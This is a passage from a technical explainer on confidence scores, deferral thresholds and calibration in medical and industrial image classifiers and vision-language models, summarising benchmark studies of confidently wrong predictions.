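More than nine in ten of the undetected errors were missed disease. About 18% of the images that the system accepted as normal showed disease, which is too many to support Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' conclusion that deferral "reliably triages confident-normal cases". The system missed 39% of the diseased cases it accepted, and a hospital that looked only at the accuracy of 0.852 would not know this. Deferral did help, because sensitivity on all the test images was even lower, at 0.461 in one part of the paper and 0.417 in another.

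The choice of test images mattered just as much. When the researchers split the images at random, so that the training and test sets had the same mix of resolutions, the most confident quarter of predictions contained no errors.

Deferring more cases sometimes raises the miss rate among the cases the system still accepts. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. At each coverage, they measured how often the system called an eye safe when it needed treatment, counting only accepted images. With softmax confidence as the score, this miss rate was 43.9% at 80% coverage and averaged 63.9% over all coverages, so it must have been even higher at many of the lower ones. A likely reason is that the network was most confident about healthy eyes, so a severe case could pass a strict threshold mainly if the network mistook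 it for a healthy one.

A score that specifically reflected the network's uncertainty about the severe grades did better, lowering the share at 80% coverage to 30.2% and the average to 28.5%. Measures that count all errors equally don't directly reward this kind of improvement, because severe cases are a minority and account for few of the errors.

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) reports a similar conflict. Albzour and Lam classified 917 cervical cell images as normal or abnormal, first with one network and then with the average of two.

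| | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 31 | 25 |
| False alarms | 21 | 11 |
| Missed abnormal cells | 10 | 14 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |

Averaging improved almost every overall measure, but it missed four more abnormal cells, and Albzour and Lam point out that a miss is the more serious error in screening. The coverage before the first error also calls for caution because it depends on a single image. If the single network's most confident error turned out to be a labelling mistake, its figure would rise to the coverage before its next most confident error.

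### Results by group and by prevalence

Errors can also cluster in one group of patients or one type of part. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined such groups in a medical classifier that had no deferral. Among men with a high body mass index, the classifier found only about 10% of those who had the condition. Its accuracy for this group was still 0.89 because most of the men didn't have the condition.

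Deferral can widen such gaps. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), selective classification can magnify differences in accuracy between groups and may even lower accuracy for the groups with the worst results to begin with, because uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data. The following invented figures show how both can happen while the overall result improves:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | All cases |
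|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors without deferral | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 (6.5%) |
| Accepted cases | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Undetected errors | 8 (1%) | 10 (25%) | 18 (2.1%) |

Overall selective risk falls by two thirds, but in the smaller group it rises from 20% to 25% because the system defers many correct predictions and only half of the errors. The smaller group may still benefit if reviewers correct the deferred cases, since its undetected errors fall from 20 to 10. But the larger group benefits far more, so deferral raises the smaller group's relative risk of receiving an unchecked wrong result from four times that of the larger group to about 11 times. The same could happen in a factory to parts from a new supplier.

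A useful test report gives coverage, selective risk and the share of missed cases separately for each class and each important group. The figures for small groups have wide confidence intervals because these groups contain few errors.

Every overall measure also depends on prevalence. In the cervical cell images, 74% were abnormal, while in real screening the great majority are normal. If both classifiers kept the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 1%, the accuracy advantage of averaging would grow from 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points, only because it raises fewer false alarms. It would still miss 40% more abnormal cells than the other classifier. Albzour and Lam caution that these rates may not carry over to screening. A test set with the wrong prevalence can still be useful if the developers report results by class, because anyone can then recalculate the overall figures for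 their own mix of cases.

### Why calibration error is a different measure

Many papers also report the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group the predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right predictions, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

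ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose one bin has 800 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them are right. Another has 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 70% are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05 in the first bin and 0.10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

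ECE does not depend on whether the wrong predictions within a bin score lower than the right ones. The 1,000 images in the earlier example, which all scored 0.90, would have an ECE of 0 but a failure AUROC of only 0.50.

The endoscopy study shows the same thing on real images. The change of resolution had made the networks overconfident, with an ECE of 0.172. Temperature scaling, fitted to some of the new images, cut the ECE to 0.036 but didn't change the order of the scores, so the undetected errors at any given coverage stayed the same.

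Error detection can improve while ECE gets worse. In the cervical cell study, averaging two networks halved the AURC but raised the ECE from 0.0247 to 0.0339. Albzour and Lam explain that averaging moves confidence towards the middle of the range, which hurts calibration, but it also lowers the confidence when only one network is confidently wrong, which makes those errors easier to detect.

ECE is not a good check for Chow's rule either, even though the rule needs calibrated scores. With 15 bins of equal width, the top bin contains every prediction with a confidence above about 93%. Scores of 94% and 99.9% are averaged together, so if one is too low and the other too high, the errors can cancel out. A factory that passes parts only at 99.9% confidence has to check the accuracy of those predictions separately.

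## Why are vision models confident when they are wrong?

A vision model's confident errors can come from the network's arithmetic, from the images and labels it learned from, or from the inspected part itself, when a defect looks just like sound metal. Developers usually respond by adding training images or recalibrating the model, but neither addresses every cause.

### Training and the softmax function

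During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. For one image, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1. It falls from 0.073 at p = 0.93 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, so training keeps pushing p up long after the network has classified the image correctly.

Once the network gets nearly all its training images right, the algorithm can reduce the loss further by scaling up all the logits. The weld in the first example had logits of 5, 2, 1 and 0 and a softmax confidence of 0.93. Doubling the logits raises that to 0.997. The same scaling also makes the network more confident in its errors on new images. Suppose a cracked weld gets logits of 3 for "no anomaly", 2 for cracking and 0 for the other two classes. The wrong answer has a probability of 0.68, which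 rises to 0.88 if the logits double and to 0.95 if they triple. Accuracy stays the same, but with tripled logits the system accepts the cracked weld at a threshold of 0.90.

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so its output cannot indicate that none of the classes fits. For example, a weld might have a fragment of the welding electrode trapped in the metal, a defect that is not among the four classes. The network might produce logits of −4 for porosity, −8 for cracking and −9 for each of the others. Every logit is low, yet softmax gives porosity a probability of 0.97, higher than the 0.93 for the ordinary sound weld. A network with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class would give porosity a probability of 0.018, and the system could defer the weld because no class fits.

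That remedy fails when an unfamiliar image produces large logits. Suppose a simple crack detector measures the longest dark line in millimetres, subtracts 3 and uses the result as the logit for "crack", with the logit for "no crack" fixed at 0. The longest crack in its training images measures 8 millimetres and scores 99.3%. A 20-millimetre scratch on the film scores 99.999996%, although the training images contained nothing like it. Many common networks behave similarly because their logits keep rising or falling roughly linearly far from the training data. Unfamiliar images don't always score high, since some produce only weak features, but nothing in ordinary training makes the score fall with distance from the training data.

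### Misleading images and labels

A network learns any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the disease or defect. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that prints a mark in the corner of each image. The mark predicts disease, so the network can lower its loss by using the mark instead of the lungs. If a sick patient walks in and is X-rayed on another machine, the network treats the missing mark as evidence of health. Researchers call a feature like this mark a shortcut. A factory can create one by photographing its defective parts on a laboratory bench and its good parts on the production line.

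Chest drains are a real example. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a drain, a tube that lets the air out. In ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs, many images labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested how well a simple classifier could recognise pneumothorax from the internal features of a medical model, Lingshu-7B. Its AUROC was 0.786 on all the images but only 0.598 when the diseased images were limited to 92 without a visible drain. A model selected those 92 images, so the second figure is rough. The drop is still worrying, because untreated patients are the ones who most need their pneumothorax detected.

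Broad classes can also hide poor performance on rare subtypes. Suppose a test set contains 950 welds with wide cracks and 50 with hairline cracks, all labelled "cracking". A network that finds 940 of the wide cracks and 10 of the hairline ones has a sensitivity of 95%, yet it misses 80% of the hairline cracks. If its training images included thousands of sound welds with faint surface lines, it has learned to classify welds with faint lines as sound, and it will do so with high confidence for many of the hairline cracks it misses. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging in 2020 and called it hidden stratification.

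Some defects look like something harmless. Of 1,000 radiographs with the same faint line, 970 may show sound welds and 30 cracked ones. An accurate score for "no anomaly" is then 97%, so a system with a 95% threshold passes all 30 cracked welds. Sometimes the system creates the resemblance by shrinking the image. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) points out that many models shrink every image to 224 or 336 pixels across. At 336 pixels, a one-pixel crack in a 640-pixel inspection image becomes about half a pixel wide and may blend into the surrounding metal.

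Random labelling mistakes in the training data tend to lower a network's confidence because similar images carry conflicting labels, although a large network may memorise the wrong labels instead. Systematic mistakes teach the network to be confidently wrong. The Pratt & Whitney inspectors twice blamed paint for a warm spot on a cracked fan blade, and a network trained on their records would learn to pass blades with such spots. If the same inspectors also labelled the test set, the network's errors would count as correct.

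Models also lose marks for answers that may be right. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined a CT scan and agreed with five of the six reference labels. It rejected the sixth, a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm. That label came from a written report, and the benchmark's developers note that only an independent clinical review could determine whether the label was wrong or the model missed the hernia.

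### What more data and recalibration can fix

| Cause | More training images | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Training keeps raising the probability | Help somewhat | Corrects the average on familiar images |
| Softmax has no option for an unknown defect | Help only with defects that someone adds as a class | No help |
| Scores grow far from the training data | Help only near the added images | No help |
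| Shortcuts | Help if they break the link, such as sick patients without the mark | No help |
| Rare subtypes | Help if they show the subtype | Little help, because common subtypes dominate the average |
| True look-alikes | No help; the system needs a sharper image or another kind of test | Gives an honest probability but catches no errors |
| Wrong labels | Help against random mistakes, not systematic ones | No help if the same mistakes affect its labels |

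Recalibration can correct only the errors that appear in the images used for it. Suppose the corner mark gives the right answer on 99% of the images a hospital has held back for recalibration. A score of 0.99 is then perfectly calibrated on those images, and temperature scaling will not change it. At another hospital, where the portable machine prints no mark, the same score may have almost no relation to accuracy. More images from the first hospital would only strengthen the shortcut, so the variety of the images matters more than their number.

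### Models that miss every case

A vision-language model turns the image into features and passes them to a language model, which writes its answer piece by piece. At each step, the language model uses softmax to assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, so it has the same weaknesses as ordinary classifiers. The confidence score can be the probability of the answer's first word, such as "yes" or "no", or a number the model writes when prompted for a confidence rating.

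Kale and Bajwa asked five small open models, which anyone can download, whether chest radiographs showed a pneumothorax. Their most reliable test used 432 images in which radiologists had outlined the trapped air and 432 without a pneumothorax.

| Model | Parameters | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 7 billion | 86.1% | 25.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 4 billion | 47.0% | 4.9% |
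| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 0% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 2 billion | 0% | 0% |

Three models missed all 432 cases, including the 144 largest. MedVLM-R1 is the least informative of the three, because it also answered "no" to 98.6% of questions about seven different findings in ChestX-ray14. The other two could find some diseases in that dataset. HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 64% of infiltrations (hazy patches in the lung) and Qwen detected 40%. Neither expressed any doubt about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and both wrote fluent explanations. Qwen would correctly describe the sign of pneumothorax and then state that it was absent.

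Qwen and HuatuoGPT-Vision answered "no" for all 864 ChestX-ray14 images, half of which showed a pneumothorax. Qwen was therefore right half the time, but its average confidence was 97.6%. The probability of "yes" still separated sick from healthy patients slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 for Qwen and 0.64 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. Because the models were wrong on every sick patient and no others, these figures are also their failure AUROCs. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the disease internally and fail at the final decision. But with AUROCs this low, a better threshold would still miss many cases or raise many false alarms.

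Experiments ruled out several simple explanations. Qwen answered "yes" to none of the 432 ChestX-ray14 cases under four different wordings of the question, and full-resolution images did not help. A larger version with 72 billion parameters found only 19 of those cases. MedGemma did improve with size, from 38% of the cases at 4 billion parameters to 57% at 27 billion. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision were both built by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B further medical training, but only Lingshu learned to find most cases. The basic design therefore doesn't prevent a model from recognising the disease, but it is unknown why HuatuoGPT-Vision's training failed.

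### High confidence on brain scans

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six open models on 4,102 images, nearly all slices from brain MRI scans. The models had to identify the type of scan, the direction of the slice, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side it was on. They also had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as confidently wrong if it was incorrect and the model's stated confidence was at least 80. The last column is calculated from the other two.

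| Model | Accuracy | Confidently wrong, of all answers | Share of errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 33.0% | about 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 42.8% | about 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 42.6% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 36.0% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 46.2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 35.7% | 73% |

Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate of the six models, but its errors were not easier to catch. Its average confidence when wrong was 97%, the highest of the six, so a system built on it with a confidence threshold of 80 would catch almost none of its errors. Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, was more confident when wrong than Gemma-3-4B was.

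These figures are not rates of misdiagnosis, because four of the five tasks do not involve deciding whether the patient has a disease, and each model saw a single slice instead of a full scan. Every model performed close to chance when identifying which side a tumour was on, which adds many errors to the total.

Some models are confident much less often than others. *RadRef* (2026), a paper on scoring radiology reports, counted a model as confident if it put the probability of a finding at 75% or more, or at 25% or less. By that standard, MedGemma-27B was confident on 55.2% of findings, with a confident false-negative rate of 17.5%. RadVLM-7B had no confident false negatives, but it was confident on only 6.5% of findings, so it would have left nearly all the work to radiologists.

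### Answers that barely depend on the image

A vision-language model can be confident without relying on the relevant part of the picture, because it has learned from its language training which answers are common. Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* on six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, software located and blurred the part of the image that mattered, such as the spoon in a question about a spoon. The model's probabilities for the next word stayed nearly the same after blurring in 40% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

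The visual features usually contained information about the blur, but it had little effect on the models' answers, much as in the pneumothorax study. Zhang took 83 images for which blurring had barely changed one model's output and trained a simple classifier on each model's visual features to tell the blurred images from the originals. The classifiers were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' preferred answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the images.

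An answer that stays the same when part of the image is blurred may still be right, since the rest of the image may be enough to answer the question. When Qwen3-VL-8B was asked whether an object was present, its error rate was 10.5% among the fifth of cases least affected by blurring and zero among the most affected fifth. On a set of questions about fine visual details, the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 15% among the least affected fifth and 25% among the most affected. The test images were general pictures and diagrams, not medical scans or industrial parts.

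In a related test on radiographs, Kale and Bajwa replaced each image with one from another patient who had the opposite label for the finding in question. A model that used the image should have changed its answer. Among images with disease, the swap changed Lingshu's answers 46 percentage points more often than harmless edits such as rotating the image by two degrees. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference was only 7.5 points.

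### Leading models in 2026

Larger commercial models make fewer of these errors but still make many with high confidence. The Centre for Responsible Autonomous Systems in Healthcare (CRASH Lab) at Ashoka University in India tests them on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a benchmark of difficult radiology cases. In September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, diagnosed 30% of the cases correctly, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Google's next model overtook the trainees on the same 50 cases within three months, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

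The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A correct answer earns more points the more confident it is, a wrong answer given with the same confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models, especially the open and medical ones, would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

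In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven systems, including Claude Fable 5, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, that doctors expected to mislead a model. The systems passed only 47 of 224 evaluations. When they failed a case, none of them expressed uncertainty, asked for better images or declined to answer. All seven missed a hidden second fracture on one hip radiograph, and Sharma and colleagues report that models often stopped looking after the first finding. The results are weak evidence of everyday error rates, because the cases were deliberately hard and no doctors took the test for comparison. The researchers may also sell evaluations based on the test.

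A model's stated confidence can be almost constant. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and the older GPT-4o-mini rated their confidence in their first diagnosis at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 on average. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with dermatologists' confidence on the same cases.

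Much of the models' weakness is in reading the image rather than in medical knowledge. *ABRA* (2026) had models operate radiology software and assign BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 when the software supplied the findings. When they had to find the abnormalities themselves, their scores fell to 0.32 and 0.64, respectively.

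Vision models have similar trouble with industrial images. In *Inspect Before You Decide*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMAD, a benchmark of 8,366 images of manufactured and packaged goods. Each model also saw one example of a normal item. GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether an item was defective 70.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1%, compared with 95.2% for human experts and 86.9% for ordinary people. Companies have since released newer models, so these scores may understate what the best ones can do.

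Zooming in on the image corrects some of these errors. Chen and colleagues built a system that enlarges suspicious areas, compares them with the normal example and then reconsiders the first answer. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B first classified a transistor with one bent lead as normal, but corrected the mistake with close-ups of the leads. Across the benchmark, zooming raised the model's accuracy in spotting defective items from 73.1% to 78.9% without further training, although accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.8% on one of the four image collections. On another, the model found 38 defects on the second look that it had missed on the first, but missed 5 that it had originally found.

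## How many errors do a model's own confidence scores catch?

A classifier's logits can yield several confidence scores with almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the logits to make its prediction. Softmax confidence is the simplest. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that it separates right predictions from wrong ones well above chance, and researchers have since tried to improve on it.

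### Five scores from one set of logits

Suppose a weld classifier with three classes gives a radiograph logits of 4 for no anomaly, 2 for porosity and 1 for cracking. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The same three logits yield five different scores:

| Score | Calculation | Value | Confident when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Highest probability | 0.844 | High |
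| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.524 | Low |
| Top-two margin | Highest logit minus second highest | 2 | High |
| Maximum logit | Highest logit | 4 | High |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(zₖ) | −4.17 | Low |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and ln 3, or about 1.10, if the three classes share it equally. Energy is usually close to the negative of the maximum logit, because the largest exponential dominates the sum.

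Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 1, −1 and −2. Softmax confidence, entropy and the margin stay the same, but the maximum logit drops to 1 and the energy rises to −1.17. These two scores therefore also reflect how strongly the image matches any class at all. For the weld with a trapped electrode fragment, the maximum logit was only −4, so a threshold on this score could have deferred that image. But the overall size of the logits can also vary for reasons unrelated to whether the prediction is right.

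With only two classes, softmax confidence, entropy and the margin rank cases in the same order, because all three depend only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes, they can disagree. For example, a weld with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same softmax confidence as one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second prediction is more certain by margin, which is larger, but the first is more certain by entropy, which is lower.

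### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images held back from training. Values above 1 lower confidence, and values below 1 raise it. At T = 2, the confidence of 0.844 in the example falls to 0.63.

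For two classes, let d be the gap between the higher and the lower logit. The formula then simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

A larger gap gives a higher confidence at any T, so changing T does not change the order of the welds by confidence. Welds with gaps of 3 and 1 have confidences of 0.95 and 0.73 at T = 1, and 0.82 and 0.62 at T = 2.

With three classes, temperature scaling can change the order of confidence scores. A weld with logits of 2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.88, and one with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has 0.91. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.69, so the first weld now ranks higher. Such swaps make little difference in practice. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared softmax confidence with and without temperature scaling in 48 runs on photographs and retinal scans. The average failure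 AUROC was 0.876 either way.

Temperature scaling does help with ranking in one way, by reducing ties caused by rounding. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which is too coarse to distinguish 0.99999999 from 1. If the top logit leads by 20 in one image and by 30 in another, both get a confidence of exactly 1 and their order is lost. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the failure AUROC of one very accurate network from 0.949 to 0.859 on CIFAR-10. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax. Without either fix, a new score may appear better than softmax confidence only because rounding lowered the softmax result.

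### Three benchmarks

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs on CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and photographs of the retina. The scores included averages over several networks, distances between image features, and the output of a second network trained to predict errors. Where possible, all the scores used the same classifier, so that none could gain an advantage just because its classifier made fewer errors.

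No score consistently beat softmax confidence, and this held when the researchers repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. The scores were useful, with a failure AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. But even when the threshold deferred 20% of the correct predictions, the system still accepted a very high share of the errors on most datasets.

These test images came from roughly the same sources as the training images. Jaeger and colleagues added distribution shifts and tested 13 scores on six image collections, mostly general photographs such as wildlife pictures and house numbers. Softmax confidence was again best or close to best, either from one pass through the network or averaged over many passes with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

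The exception was images from classes absent in training. One network was trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. On new images of those classes, AURC was 7.0% with softmax confidence, 7.7% with entropy and 8.8% with the maximum logit. When the researchers added images of unknown classes from another collection, the order reversed, with 32.1% for softmax confidence, 28.9% for entropy and 27.0% for the maximum logit. However, when the unknown images were house numbers, the maximum logit was slightly worse than softmax confidence. A factory that expects new kinds of defect might therefore use the maximum logit as an additional check, but it would detect ordinary errors less well if it replaced softmax confidence.

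Bungert and colleagues brought realistic shifts to four biomedical tasks. They pooled public collections and then held back part of the data to play the role of a new site or a new variety of disease:

- For chest X-rays, they trained on two of three large collections and tested on the third.
- For skin lesions, they held back all images from one clinic, in New York or Barcelona. In a separate test, they held back certain lesion types, including actinic keratosis, which they counted as malignant.
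- For cell microscopy, they held back 10 of 51 experimental batches.
- For lung nodules on CT scans, they held back nodules with spiky edges or with an unusual texture.

They also damaged test images with blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness. The table gives the AURC for softmax confidence, averaged over three training runs. The lowest AURC among all nine scores is in brackets.

| Task | Familiar images | Damaged images | New site or batch | New variety |
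|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% (14.4%) | 18.6% (17.9%) | 23.1% (22.1%) | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% (0.5%) | 0.9% (0.9%) | 0.8% (0.8%) | 49.3% (45.5%) |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% (7.5%) | 55.6% (54.3%) | 32.4% (31.8%) | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% (4.0%) | 8.2% (7.1%) | – | 12.1% (11.5%) |

The choice of confidence score affected the results far less than the shift in the data did. On chest X-rays from a new collection, even with the best score, the AURC (the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages) was well above its level on familiar images. On new skin lesion types, it rose from 0.5% to 49.3%, about what coin-toss predictions with random confidence scores would give.

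The AURC of 49.3% doesn't separate the classifier's errors from the score's failure to rank them, but the classifier's errors alone are unlikely to explain it. If the classifier had been wrong on half of the new lesions and the score had ranked them perfectly, the AURC would have been only about 15%.

The figures in brackets overstate how well the alternatives would do in practice, because nobody knows in advance which score will do best. A confidence output that the network learns during training had the best result on new skin lesions but the worst of the nine methods on new types of lung nodule, at 20.2%. Softmax confidence averaged over dropout passes did best overall, by a small margin. None of the three benchmarks included industrial inspection, where defects are much rarer.

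### Why a score can work at one clinic and fail at another

Some results reverse between test conditions, which the averages don't show. A learned confidence output beat all other scores when the New York clinic was the new site, but not when the Barcelona clinic was. On chest X-rays, dropout made the scores worse for darkened images and better for brightened ones.

A confidence score depends on where the classifier places an image relative to the boundary between classes, and imaging conditions at different clinics shift that position in different ways. Suppose two clinics photograph the same kind of melanoma. At the first, slight blur removes some of the detail, and the classifier gives logits of 1.2 for benign and 1.0 for malignant. The prediction is wrong, but the confidence is only 0.55, so the system defers the case. At the second, a brighter camera makes the lesion look pale and smooth,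 like the benign lesions in training. The logits are now 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98, and the system accepts the wrong prediction, which a test at the first clinic would not have predicted.

Bungert and colleagues saw this pattern when they mapped the network's features. Some malignant lesions from the New York clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training images, so they lay deep among the benign ones on the map. But most undetected errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where a good confidence score would have been low.

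Two confidence scores can also differ on the same prediction. For one misclassified image from a new clinic, softmax confidence was low enough to catch the error, while a score the network had learned in training was high. A hospital therefore has to test its chosen score on its own images, and one good result elsewhere is weak evidence that the score will work for them.

### What tests from 2025 and 2026 add

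Kalita and Singh compared the five scores. They trained the final layer of four standard networks on each dataset and repeated each run three times. The table shows the average failure AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs) | Outdoor scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 |
| Top-two margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| Entropy | 0.873 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.782 |
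| Maximum logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 |
| Energy | 0.794 | 0.890 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

Softmax confidence, the margin and entropy were almost interchangeable. The maximum logit and energy did worse on ordinary photographs. Kalita and Singh attribute energy's weakness to how they trained the final layer, which left the scale of the logits unadjusted. *ShiftGuard* also found that softmax confidence and entropy ranked the errors of a ten-class photograph classifier nearly identically. Adding a measure of distance from the training images made error detection slightly worse.

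The retinal scans, only 28 pixels across, were the hardest, with an average accuracy of about 63%. Applying the AUGRC formula to the figures for softmax confidence gives about 119 undetected errors per 1,000 scans, averaged over all coverages. Random scores would give about 184 and a perfect ranking about 68.

The same study tested whether unstable predictions are more likely to be wrong. The researchers altered each image slightly, for example by rotating it two degrees or adding faint noise, and recorded whether the prediction changed. The resulting score had a failure AUROC 0.057 lower than softmax confidence and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. A small alteration can change the predicted class only if the top two logits were fairly close, and the margin between them measures that without extra passes through the model.

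This matters most for undetected errors. Each run had about 600 predictions with a softmax confidence of at least 0.90, of which about 15 were wrong. How often the label stayed the same under the alterations was barely better than chance at identifying those errors (AUROC 0.508), while the margin reached 0.773. The alterations helped with some noisy images and with images manipulated to fool the network, but the gain on noisy images did not extend to other kinds of shift.

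Softmax confidence therefore remains the baseline to beat. Kalita and Singh also cite a May 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues, in which no score performed best across medical images with realistic shifts. Most improvements over softmax confidence come from averaging several predictions, which takes more computation.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall from a perfect ranking to five causes: ambiguous images, a classifier that is too simple for the task, scores in the wrong order, too few test images, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Each needs a different remedy. Repeated labelling can help with ambiguous or mislabelled images, and a larger network can help with a difficult task. Only a score that uses new information, such as the network's features or a second model, can substantially improve the ranking.

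A strict threshold can still catch most errors if people can review enough cases. *MedJev* (2026) describes a medical vision-language model that scores every candidate answer to a question instead of writing one out. The model was right on 62.33% of 36,286 test examples, and on 92.67% of the 14.4% with the highest confidence. By these figures, sending the other 85.6% to people for review would catch about 13,300 of the 13,700 errors, or 97%. But people would also have to check about 17,800 correct answers, and roughly 380 errors would be missed.

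### Asking a model how sure it is

A vision-language model's confidence score can be a number that the model writes (stated confidence) or the probability it assigned to its answer (internal confidence). *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) gives typical prompts for obtaining stated confidence on medical images. Each prompt includes the model's own answer and requests a score from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be correct. One version of the method averages the scores from four differently worded prompts.

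Internal confidence comes from the probabilities of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model writes. For yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes" among the five most likely first tokens, then divides that sum by the total for "yes" and "no". If the "yes" tokens total 0.60 and the "no" tokens total 0.36, the probability of "yes" is 0.60 / 0.96, or 0.625. The method fails for a model that writes its reasoning before its answer, because the first token is not part of the answer.

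*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two scores on the same predictions. Two open models with about 2 billion parameters each, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, identified the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options for each. Ferdous then repeated the test on 18 degraded versions of the photographs, with problems such as blur, glare or poor light. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

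Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, regardless of its accuracy. The table gives the failure AUROC for five conditions that had enough errors to be informative.

| Condition | Errors per 100 photographs | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
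| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

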